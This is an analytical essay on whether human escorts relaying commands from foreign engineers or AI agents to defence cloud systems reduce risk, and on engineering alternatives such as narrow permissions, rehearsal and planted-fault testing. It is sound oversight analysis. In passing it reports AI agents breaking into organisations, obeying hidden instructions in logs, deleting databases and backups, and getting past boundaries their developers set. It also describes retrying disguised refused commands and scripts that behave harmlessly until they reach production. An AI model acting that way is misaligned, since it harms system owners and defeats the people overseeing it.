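The Pentagon's rules sorted people largely by citizenship, which is a poor measure of trustworthiness. They barred every foreign engineer from access, including the great majority who would have done no harm. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong met the citizenship requirement for his government contract job and then let a developer in China use his laptop. Citizenship indicates which government can pressure a person, but not whether that person is honest or competent.

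An AI agent has no citizenship, so the nearest equivalent would be to judge a model by the country or company it comes from. An American model from a well-known developer would then count as cleared and a Chinese one as dangerous. This approach has some basis, because a government could press a developer to build a hidden weakness into a model, and a developer controls its model's training far more completely than any state controls a citizen. Where the model runs also matters, because that determines who can demand the records.

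But a model's origin has little bearing on the other reasons to distrust it. A model from a friendly country can misread a log, obey a stranger's hidden instruction or delete the wrong database. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and three other organisations came from two of the best-known American developers. Nadella applied his advice both to closed models, which only their developers can run or inspect, and to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

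It would also be a mistake to clear a model once and assume that the clearance lasts. Microsoft rescreens its ordinary engineers every two years, which is reasonable because people mostly change slowly. But GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, from the same company, got in every time it finished a run, so tests of the older model would have badly misled an owner about what the newer one could do. Even a single version can work reliably one day and be hijacked the next by something it reads in a log. A clearance would therefore have to cover a particular version doing a particular job with particular material.

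## How much risk does a human relay remove?

A short formula gives a rough estimate of what an escort is worth. It multiplies the number of harmful commands sent in a year that nobody stops by the average irreversible damage per command.

Remaining expected loss = n × h × (1 − d) × L × (1 − r)

"Expected" means the average over many possible years, most of which may pass without any loss.

| Symbol | Meaning | What an escort can do about it |
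|---|---|---|
| n | Commands the less-trusted party sends in a year | Hold the credentials, so that she can't send more outside the session |
| h | Share of those commands that are harmful | Record the session, which may deter sabotage |
| d | Share of harmful commands stopped before they run | Screen each command |
| L | Loss from one harmful command that runs | Stop the session, if the harm unfolds slowly |
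| r | Share of that loss later undone | Keep a record that helps others find and reverse the damage |

The escort needs to understand the commands only to screen them. Deterrence lowers h only for deliberate harm, since it can't prevent honest mistakes. Because the terms multiply, a backup that restores 70 per cent of the loss reduces risk as much as an escort who stops 70 per cent of the harmful commands.

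### One harmful command a year

Suppose an engineer sends 4,800 commands a year, one of which is harmful and would cause an unrecoverable loss of $1 million. An unskilled escort stops 20 per cent of harmful commands and a skilled one stops 70 per cent, roughly the range in the code-review experiments. Both also wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless commands. All these numbers are illustrative. The 4,800 commands are based on 400 sessions a month, in line with the hundreds that Insight Global's team handled for engineers in China. This counts one command per session, though a real session would usually involve more.

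| | No screening | Unskilled escort | Skilled escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands stopped per year | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| False alarms per year | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Share of alarms that are real | n/a | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Remaining expected loss per year | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $300,000 |

Even the unskilled escort looks like good value, which is probably the best argument for a human relay. At two minutes a command, he spends 160 hours a year checking, which costs less than $5,500 at the wages Insight Global has advertised, and he prevents an average loss of $200,000. He would still pay for himself if a harmful command came only once in 35 years.

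It does depend on the owner being able to accept the other $800,000. According to ProPublica, the US government has said that losing control of the data in Microsoft's high-impact cloud could have a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect". A larger L makes any escort easier to justify but a d of 20 per cent harder to accept.

### Why most alarms are false

The skilled escort is much better at his job, yet nearly 99 per cent of his alarms are still false. The reason is the base rate, meaning how common harmful commands are to begin with. If f is the share of harmless commands that he wrongly flags, the share of his alarms that are real is

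h × d ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

When h is tiny, f matters far more than d. People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the standard account in computer security, starts with a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

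Axelsson then imagines a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the alarm goes off for one harmless event in 1,000, it will produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 per cent of alarms will be real even if the system catches every intrusion. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. The detection rate has much less effect. At that false alarm rate, catching 70 per cent of intrusions instead of all of them lowers the share of real alarms only from 66 to 58 per cent.

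By the same arithmetic, half of the skilled escort's alarms would be real only if he wrongly flagged no more than one harmless command in about 6,900, which is fewer than one a year.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre over four years and could link only 0.01 per cent to successful attacks. About half were "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detected the activity it was looking for, but the activity had a legitimate reason. An escort would see many of these. An escort should question a command that deletes files or opens a port, but the repair will nearly always require it.

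Forty-eight false alarms a year is less than one a week, so an escort would have time to investigate them all. But Axelsson thought the system would still fail, because people learn to ignore alarms that are nearly always false, however few there are.

Rarity also affects whether people raise an alarm at all. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search X-ray images of luggage. Players found 92 per cent of the banned items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The harmful command in the example is about seven times rarer than that 0.15 per cent threshold. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that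 when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to say they have found one, but no worse at telling targets from other things. The effect may be somewhat exaggerated, since the smaller studies found larger shifts. Searching a picture is also not the same as reading a command.

If the effect carries over to escorts, lowering h also lowers d. Suppose a better AI agent halves the share of commands that are harmful, and the skilled escort, who now sees even fewer of them, stops 60 per cent instead of 70. The remaining loss falls from $300,000 to $200,000. If d had stayed at 70 per cent, the loss would have fallen to $150,000.

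### A hundred times the commands

Suppose an AI agent takes over and sends 480,000 commands a year. Checking each one for two minutes would take 16,000 hours, or about nine full-time staff working 1,800 hours a year. They would raise about 4,800 false alarms, roughly 19 every working day. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

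Whether this is worth paying for depends on how h, the harmful share of commands, changes. If it stays the same, there will be 100 harmful commands a year. Unskilled escorts will let 80 of them through and skilled ones 30, and almost any amount of checking will pay for itself. But if the extra commands are all routine and there is still only one harmful command a year, the escorts will be as effective as before but will have a hundred times as much harmless text to read. Nine unskilled escorts will then cost between $288,000 and $544,000 to prevent an average loss of $200,000.

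An employer in that position will want the escort to spend less time on each command. Nobody knows how quickly the escort's d would fall, but we can get some idea by assuming that each second of reading gives him the same chance of noticing the problem if he hasn't already.

| Time per command | Full-time staff needed | Skilled escort stops | Unskilled escort stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 8.9 | 70% | 20% |
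| 1 minute | 4.4 | 45% | 11% |
| 30 seconds | 2.2 | 26% | 5% |
| 13.5 seconds | 1 | 13% | 2% |

If one person did all the checking, a skilled escort with 13 seconds per command would stop fewer harmful commands than an unskilled one with two minutes. This estimate is too pessimistic for a command that plainly deletes a database, which a person can recognise in a few seconds. It is too optimistic for a long script, which nobody could read in 13 seconds. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists moving too fast among the conditions under which a person is present but "not genuinely overseeing anything."

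### What the relay itself costs

Escorts add delay as well as wages. If each false alarm holds up a repair for an hour, the original escort causes 48 hours of delay a year, and the AI agent's escorts cause 4,800. Some of the delayed repairs will be security patches, and the system stays vulnerable to other attackers until they are installed.

The escort can also make mistakes. Pasting avoids most spelling errors, but he can still paste into the wrong window, miss the last line or run something twice. If he makes one such mistake per 1,000 commands, another invented number, he would make about five a year, or 480 at the AI agent's volume. Most would at worst produce an error message. But these mistakes happen after the screening, so even an escort who screened every command perfectly could make them.

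The formula also leaves out what the less-trusted party learns about the system. Even a d of 100 per cent would not prevent that. A relay reveals no more than direct access would, but everything the engineer learns is an extra loss compared with having cleared staff do the repair.

### When people relax because someone is watching

An owner who has an escort may take less care over backups, permissions and monitoring. Even a modest lapse would cancel the benefit of the unskilled escort, who leaves 80 per cent of the loss. If the other safeguards then let through 25 per cent more, the total loss is the same as with no escort. With the skilled escort, the losses that get past the other safeguards would have to more than triple to cancel the benefit.

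There is some evidence that organisations drop other safeguards when a human is there to step in, but little of it is direct. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving and relied on the driver to intervene. The computer detected 1.3 seconds before the crash that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber hadn't designed it to alert the driver. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), the driver began steering less than a second before the impact and braked only after it. Uber said it had disabled the braking system to reduce erratic driving, but it seems very unlikely that it would have done so with nobody in the seat.

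Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they give governments a "false sense of security" in adopting flawed algorithms. Green also argued that the policies shift blame from the agencies and suppliers who chose the algorithm to the employees who operate it, much as Meta's spokesperson suggested that a more careful engineer would have avoided the company's data exposure. Green analyzed policy documents and earlier research but did not measure whether agencies had dropped other protections.

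Experiments on double-checking come closer to measuring how much risk a human relay removes. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, alone or in pairs. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. When the marks were hidden, nobody reduced their effort. In an earlier study that Cymek describes, people checking a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but not after a less reliable one.

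People seem to relax in proportion to how good they think the other check is. That is sensible if they are right, but dangerous if an owner wrongly believes his escort is skilled.

Researchers have had a similar debate about guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can make a site less secure, partly through "overcompensation", in which people who feel better protected take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, though a simulation can't show how real owners behave. *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* replies that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about how many guards to use, but don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

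No public document shows that Microsoft or the Pentagon neglected a particular safeguard because of the escorts. Escorting carried less risk than giving the foreign engineers direct access, but probably more than hiring US citizens, which Defense officials had suggested.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that harmful commands arrive at random, which is reasonable for mistakes but not for sabotage. Suppose an escort stops 90 per cent of harmful commands during three-quarters of his work, and 10 per cent during the rest, when he is tired or a system is down. If mistakes are spread evenly across his work, he stops 70 per cent of them on average, but a spy can wait for the bad quarter and face only a 10 per cent chance of being stopped. Axelsson mentions a similar piece of old security wisdom, that a burglar should strike during normal working hours, when the guards are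 used to false alarms.

The less-trusted party may also be able to disguise a refused command and try again. If the escort has an independent 70 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the command will get through within three attempts about two times in three. An AI agent might retry in this way without bad intent, because it is looking for another way to finish the job.

Averages are also a poor guide when one command can do almost unlimited harm. The formula gives the same value to a sure loss of $1 million and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion, but the second could destroy the owner. In that case, the useful number is the chance that at least one harmful command gets through. With one harmful command a year and a d of 70 per cent, that chance is 97 per cent over ten years. Even with a d of 99 per cent, it is nearly 10 per cent.

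Owners also rarely know d. Pradeep Nair's assurance about Microsoft's system was in effect a claim about the result of this formula, but he gave no figure for any of its terms. It would be hard to estimate d from experience. If an escort faced ten harmful commands in ten years and stopped seven, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent, and the owner might never find out about the three he missed. Even professionals can have very low detection rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to exercise independent judgment, rather than just a claim that a human is involved.

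The share of interactions that are harmful is just as uncertain. Even if every attack through Insight Global's escorts would have been discovered, finding none in 12,000 interactions is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about one in 4,000, which is higher than the rate in the example.

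## What would make the human relay a real check?

The US government's main responses to the discovery of Microsoft's escorts mostly concern who may write or check a command. In September 2025 the Pentagon kept escorts but set a higher standard for them, and in December Congress barred access from China and other adversary countries. Ordinary engineering can make the command itself easier to check and limit the damage if the escort makes a mistake.

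### Qualified escorts and better logs

The Pentagon's new standard is in its Security Requirements Guide for cloud companies. ProPublica reported that it allows only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud systems and requires escorts to be technically qualified in the particular code, system or technology involved. A clearance alone therefore no longer qualifies someone to be an escort.

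This standard is hard to meet across a whole cloud. Someone who can check a firewall update may know little about databases, so a company needs cleared specialists in everything it maintains and has to match each escort to the job. Microsoft started using escorts because it lacked such people, and the wages Insight Global has advertised are unlikely to attract them.

The new rule on logs is easier to follow. Each log must identify the escort and the person escorted, including the country of origin, and give details of the commands and the settings they changed. An investigator could then see that an escort opened a firewall port for a particular engineer in India, not just that the escort's account opened it. But the log doesn't help the escort decide whether the port should be open.

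Some politicians wanted a stricter rule. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written in July that foreign engineers from any country "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems", ProPublica reported. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, Senator Tom Cotton also wanted to exclude all foreigners, "regardless of whether a U.S. citizen is supervising." The September guide still allowed escorted engineers from countries the Pentagon doesn't consider adversaries.

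### Citizenship or location

President Trump signed the defence law, Public Law 119-60, on 18 December 2025. Published accounts differ on whom its cloud provision covers. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an article for government contractors, identifies the provision as section 1692 and describes a ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries, even if an American supervises them. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located in certain nations", and ProPublica also describes a ban on people based there.

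Location seems the likelier test. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026), an official notice of an audit that the law required, refers to contractors "located in" countries of concern. GovWin IQ's description closely follows an earlier House proposal, Representative Elise Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), which would have barred citizens of these countries "regardless of whether the individual is supervised" by a US citizen. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 NDAA* had described the House draft in the same terms, so the later article may have repeated wording that Congress changed.

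A citizenship test would exclude a Chinese engineer who lives in Canada but admit an American who lives in Shenzhen, and a location test would do the reverse. A location test addresses the worry about pressure from China's security services fairly well, since they can most easily reach people inside the country. But the engineer in Canada may have parents in Shanghai whom they could pressure. Location is also easy to fake, and the developer who used Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong's laptop hid his location for months.

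ProPublica reports that the law covers both direct and indirect access, so it would probably rule out a relay for any engineer it applies to, even with a better escort.

### View-only access

In August 2025, Hegseth's office suggested that some foreign engineers might continue to support Pentagon systems with "view-only" capabilities. For example, if a database keeps running out of memory, an engineer abroad could watch a shared screen and suggest that one setting is too high, and a cleared administrator who understands databases would decide whether to lower it. This is much safer than a relay, as long as the administrator actually makes the decision.

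View-only access still lets the engineer learn about the system. Stefanik's amendment addressed this by defining indirect access to include receiving technical details, such as system configurations, network architecture, security controls and access logs. An engineer who watched someone repair a firewall would see several of these. The definition would have barred citizens of the listed countries from view-only access, but it would also have made it risky to send them even an error message. Press accounts of the final law don't say whether Congress kept this definition.

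An owner can reduce what an outside engineer learns by having software replace server names and network addresses with labels such as "server A" before she sees them. This takes little effort, but it hides details that are needed to diagnose some faults. For example, if two machines share an address by mistake, she needs to know that the addresses match.

The Pentagon revised its guide again on 30 June 2026. In *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), the consultancy InfusionPoints interprets the new version as allowing escorts only for physical access by people such as cleaners and delivery workers. On this reading, anyone who runs commands, views protected information or provides technical support has to meet the personnel rules themselves. Staff with access to systems at Levels 4, 5 and 6 need a Tier 3 background investigation, the kind the government uses for secret clearances. If InfusionPoints is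 right, the Pentagon has largely given up on both the relay and view-only access for unvetted engineers.

This interpretation calls for caution. InfusionPoints sells help with meeting the rules, so it benefits if the rules look demanding. The January 2025 guide also had a provision on escorting cleaners, and Microsoft's digital escorts operated alongside that provision for months. InfusionPoints doesn't mention the September 2025 clause on qualified escorts, which may or may not have survived. It also expects companies to get temporary permission for staff who haven't yet met the standard.

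InfusionPoints supports the aim but wants the Pentagon to phase the rules in, because companies can't control how quickly the government completes background investigations. A company that can't get enough staff through them will have the same problem that led Microsoft to use escorts, and AI agents will look like an attractive solution.

### Fewer commands to judge

An owner can replace free-form commands with a short list of permitted operations. When the engineer or AI agent asks to restart web server 12, software that the owner controls runs the right command. The less-trusted party never writes the command, so it can't slip in a second instruction. On a Linux server, an administrator can do something similar with a rule that lets an account run only `systemctl restart nginx`, which restarts a common web server program.

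The rules that limit the account need care. Even permission to edit a single settings file as an administrator may let the account do anything, because many text editors can start other programs. An operation that restarts one server should also refuse a request to restart all of them.

The bigger weakness is that owners call in outside experts mostly for faults that nobody foresaw, and a list can't cover those. A list can still give the escort more time for such faults. If four-fifths of the 4,800 commands in the earlier example came from a list, he would have 960 left to check and could spend ten minutes on each instead of two without working longer hours.

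Just-in-time access, which Microsoft's Lockbox provides, limits the remaining commands. To renew a security certificate, an agent might get permission to write to one folder on one server for 30 minutes. But an agent with permission to change a firewall can also open it to everyone, so just-in-time access can't stop a harmful command that the job's permissions allow.

### Seeing the effect first

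Rehearsing a job on a copy of the system lets people see what a command does without understanding how it works. DISA recommends that organisations try its published security settings in a "representative test environment" before using them on a production system. Before a database upgrade, an administrator could restore last night's backup to a separate machine, run the upgrade there, and compare the number of customer records before and after. An escort with no programming experience could see if the count had fallen from two million to twelve.

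Rehearsal can also shorten the relay. If the copy contains only invented data, the engineer can work on it directly, try fifty commands until she finds the fix, and then send one finished script for the production system. The escort would check that script once, after the owner's staff had seen it work. This especially suits an AI agent, because its mistakes on the copy would do very little harm.

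A hostile author can still get around a rehearsal by writing a script that checks the date or the machine's name and runs harmlessly until it reaches the production system. The copy used for the rehearsal also has to be realistic, but if the owner fills it with real data, the engineer gets the confidential records that the escort was there to protect.

Some tools also list a command's effects before it runs. Many commands in PowerShell, the language that Insight Global wanted its escorts to know, accept the `-WhatIf` option, which describes the change without making it. Terraform, a widely used program for setting up cloud systems, produces a plan that ends with a count of what it will add, change and destroy. If the job is to update one firewall rule and the plan lists a database to destroy, the escort should reject the plan.

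The owner's own tools have to produce this statement, because an engineer who writes her own script can make its `-WhatIf` option print whatever she likes. The escort can check a database command himself by running it inside a transaction, which lets him undo the change before it becomes permanent. He would roll it back, for example, if the engineer said she was deleting three duplicate records and the database reported three million deletions.

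Even an accurate statement may be hard for the escort to understand. In a firewall rule, changing the permitted addresses from `10.0.0.0/8` to `0.0.0.0/0` opens a service to the whole internet instead of only to machines on private networks. An escort may see that one line has changed without realizing that it matters. A better statement would be "any computer on the internet will be able to connect."

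### A second expert

The most direct way to close the skill gap is independent review by a second expert. For a firewall change, a cleared network engineer would read the original ticket, decide roughly which rules should change, and only then look at the proposed command. He shouldn't hear the author's explanation first, since it would influence his judgment.

He may not be able to diagnose the fault, but checking a repair is often easier than working one out. He also doesn't need to attend every session. If he reviewed the riskiest 5 per cent of the 4,800 commands for half an hour each, he would spend 120 hours a year. For an AI agent's 480,000 commands, the same policy would take 12,000 hours, or nearly seven full-time experts, so the owner would have to review a much smaller share.

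A second AI model could do some of this work more cheaply. Anthropic's auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands in its test than people did. A model from a different developer is less likely to share the agent's mistakes, though the two may have learned from much of the same text. An owner could let the model review everything and send the doubtful cases to the human expert. Who decides what counts as risky matters a great deal, because someone writing a hostile command will try to make it look routine.

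### Rollout and reversal

An owner with many similar machines can make a change on a few of them first. It might install a security patch on 10 of its 1,000 servers, wait an hour, install it on another 100, and then do the rest. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A staged rollout would probably have revealed the problem after a small fraction of those crashes.

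Staging catches changes that break something quickly. It won't reveal a backdoor that sits unused for a year, and it doesn't work for a system that exists only once, such as a central database. It also leaves most machines unpatched for longer.

An owner can also make sure that it can undo a change. Juniper network equipment has a command, `commit confirmed 10`, that applies new settings and restores the old ones after ten minutes unless someone confirms the change. An engineer who accidentally locks everyone out of the network only has to wait. A person or program that has tested the connection should confirm the change, because an agent that mistakes a failed change for a successful one would confirm it.

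For databases, reversal depends on backups, and an owner doesn't know whether a backup works until someone has restored it. Staff could restore the latest one to a spare machine once a month and time the process. The backups also need to be inaccessible to the agent. PocketOS lost its production database and its backups together because one token could delete both. Backups can't reverse a leak, so they do little for an owner that mainly fears spying.

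### Testing the escort with planted faults

Airports measure how well screeners spot rare threats by using threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if he sees a threat, and the software then shows whether it was artificial and records his answer. His employer learns how often he catches these images, and he gets regular practice at finding threats.

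Evidence from baggage screening suggests that such tests are needed. Players of the luggage game described earlier missed most of the rarest items, and professional screeners can also do badly. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including passenger searches as well as X-ray screening, but they show how badly a check can fail when most of what it inspects is harmless.

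A system owner could test escorts in the same way. An expert would write harmful commands that suit the job, and software would occasionally replace the engineer's or agent's next command with one of them. The terminal would block the planted command even if the escort approved it. Anthropic did essentially this when it showed its testers a dangerous command that could do no damage.

Suppose the owner plants one fault for every 100 of the 4,800 commands, or 48 a year, and the escort catches 34 of them. His true detection rate for that kind of fault is probably between 56 and 83 per cent. That range is too wide to tell a good escort from a slightly better one, but it easily separates him from someone who catches 20 per cent. If a team of 50 shared the work, each member would see only about one planted fault a year, so the owner could estimate the team's detection rate but not any individual's.

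Planted faults would also give the escort much less reason to conclude that his suspicions are always wrong. In the earlier example, only 1.4 per cent of a skilled escort's alarms were real. With 48 planted faults, about 42 per cent of his alarms would be correct, counting the planted ones, even if he raised as many false alarms as before.

The score would depend heavily on which faults the owner planted. An escort who catches every command that deletes a database may still miss a subtle change to a firewall, so the owner should report the catch rate for each type of fault separately. The owner should also count false alarms, because an escort who refuses every command will catch every planted fault. Escorts might learn to recognise the test author's style. Worse, they might mistake a real attack for another test, so they should have to treat every suspicious command as real until told otherwise.

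The same tests could check whether anyone respects a refusal. The owner could plant a fault during an outage, when managers are impatient, and see whether they support the escort or tell him to carry on. The Swedish Transport Agency would probably have failed this test.

### What the measures cost

None of the engineering measures requires a human relay, and they work just as well if the engineer or agent has their own limited account. The delays below are rough estimates because they depend on the system.

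| Measure | Use with an AI agent | Added delay | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted operations | Good for routine repairs | Almost none | Engineers to write and maintain each operation |
| Just-in-time access | Good, since software can grant and remove it for each task | Seconds to minutes | Someone to set the limits and decide unusual requests |
| Rehearsal on a copy | Very good, since the agent can repeat a job many times | Minutes to hours | Someone to keep the copy realistic |
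| Readable statement of changes | Good, if the agent doesn't write it | Seconds to minutes | Few, where suitable tools exist |
| Second expert | Practical only for the riskiest commands | Minutes to a day | Cleared specialists, who are scarce |
| Staged rollout | Good for large groups of similar machines | Hours to days | Few, once automated |
| Tested reversal | Very good for mistakes, of little use against leaks | Minutes per change | Staff to practise restoring backups |
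| Planted faults | Can test a human escort or an AI reviewer | About two minutes per fault | Experts to write the faults |

Planted-fault testing is the only measure here that needs a reviewer, because it tests one. If an expert took an hour to write each of the 48 faults, the work would take a little over a week each year, which is small compared with the risk of trusting a check that nobody has measured.

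### Official guidance on AI agents

The Pentagon's personnel rules are written for people. The June 2026 guide, as InfusionPoints quotes it, treats all of a cloud company's "personnel" with access to the systems as administrators. An AI agent isn't personnel and can't undergo a background investigation. InfusionPoints tells companies to trace access through automation so they can find the people behind it. A company could therefore vet everyone who operates an agent and still know very little about what the agent will do.

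The December 2025 law deals with AI separately. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, section 1513 requires the defense secretary to develop a security framework for AI systems the department acquires. The framework has to cover tampering, theft, supply chains, insider threats, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. It is mostly meant to protect AI systems from attackers. Section 1513 doesn't mention AI agents or specify who should approve their commands.

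Section 1532 orders the Pentagon to remove AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems and bars contractors from using it on defence contracts, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. The secretary must also consider issuing guidance against AI from other companies linked to China and other listed countries. These origin-based rules may reduce the risk of a foreign government tampering with a model, but they don't address ordinary mistakes.

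Guidance for power stations, waterworks and other industrial sites puts more emphasis on human control. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia and other countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions, build in ways to fail safely, and remember that humans remain responsible for safety. This is sensible, but "a human in the loop" could describe anyone from a qualified engineer with time to think to an escort who pastes whatever he receives. An operator would still need to decide which of the escort's four jobs that person can do, and then test whether they can.

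### Narrow permissions instead of a relay

An owner could drop the relay and give the AI agent its own account with narrow permissions. Those permissions would apply equally to the first command and the ten-thousandth, whereas a human relay gets tired. The log would record the agent's actions under its own name, nobody would paste a command into the wrong window, and repairs would go faster.

A relay can give an agent more power than it would otherwise have. If the escort logs in as a full administrator, every command he pastes for the agent runs with those rights. An agent whose own account could only restart one web server would be much safer, even with nobody watching. The owner could also narrow the escort's rights, but the escort would then add less protection.

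Suppose permissions stop half of the harmful commands in the earlier example and backups restore half of the remaining loss. The expected loss falls from $1 million a year to $250,000, which is less than the $300,000 that would remain with a skilled escort alone. Adding him to those safeguards would reduce it to $75,000, provided that he doesn't tend to miss the same commands they do. He would still prevent an average loss of $175,000 a year, compared with only $50,000 for an unskilled escort.

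The best argument for keeping the relay is that people often set permissions badly. Amazon blamed misconfigured access for the Kiro interruption, and many Claude Code users have written rules that allow almost anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents get past boundaries their own staff had designed. If an agent has no credentials, safety depends on fewer of these settings being right. A person can also respond to something nobody wrote a rule for, such as a request to delete a storage volume during a routine test.

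Narrow permissions also can't cover every job. Someone rebuilding a failed login system may need control over every account on it, and the repair couldn't succeed with fewer rights. These jobs are fairly rare, so an owner could have a qualified person rehearse the repair, read each command and take as long as necessary. For the thousands of restarts and certificate renewals in between, an escort would mostly be waiting for something to go wrong, and a permitted operation with a tested way to undo it would work better.
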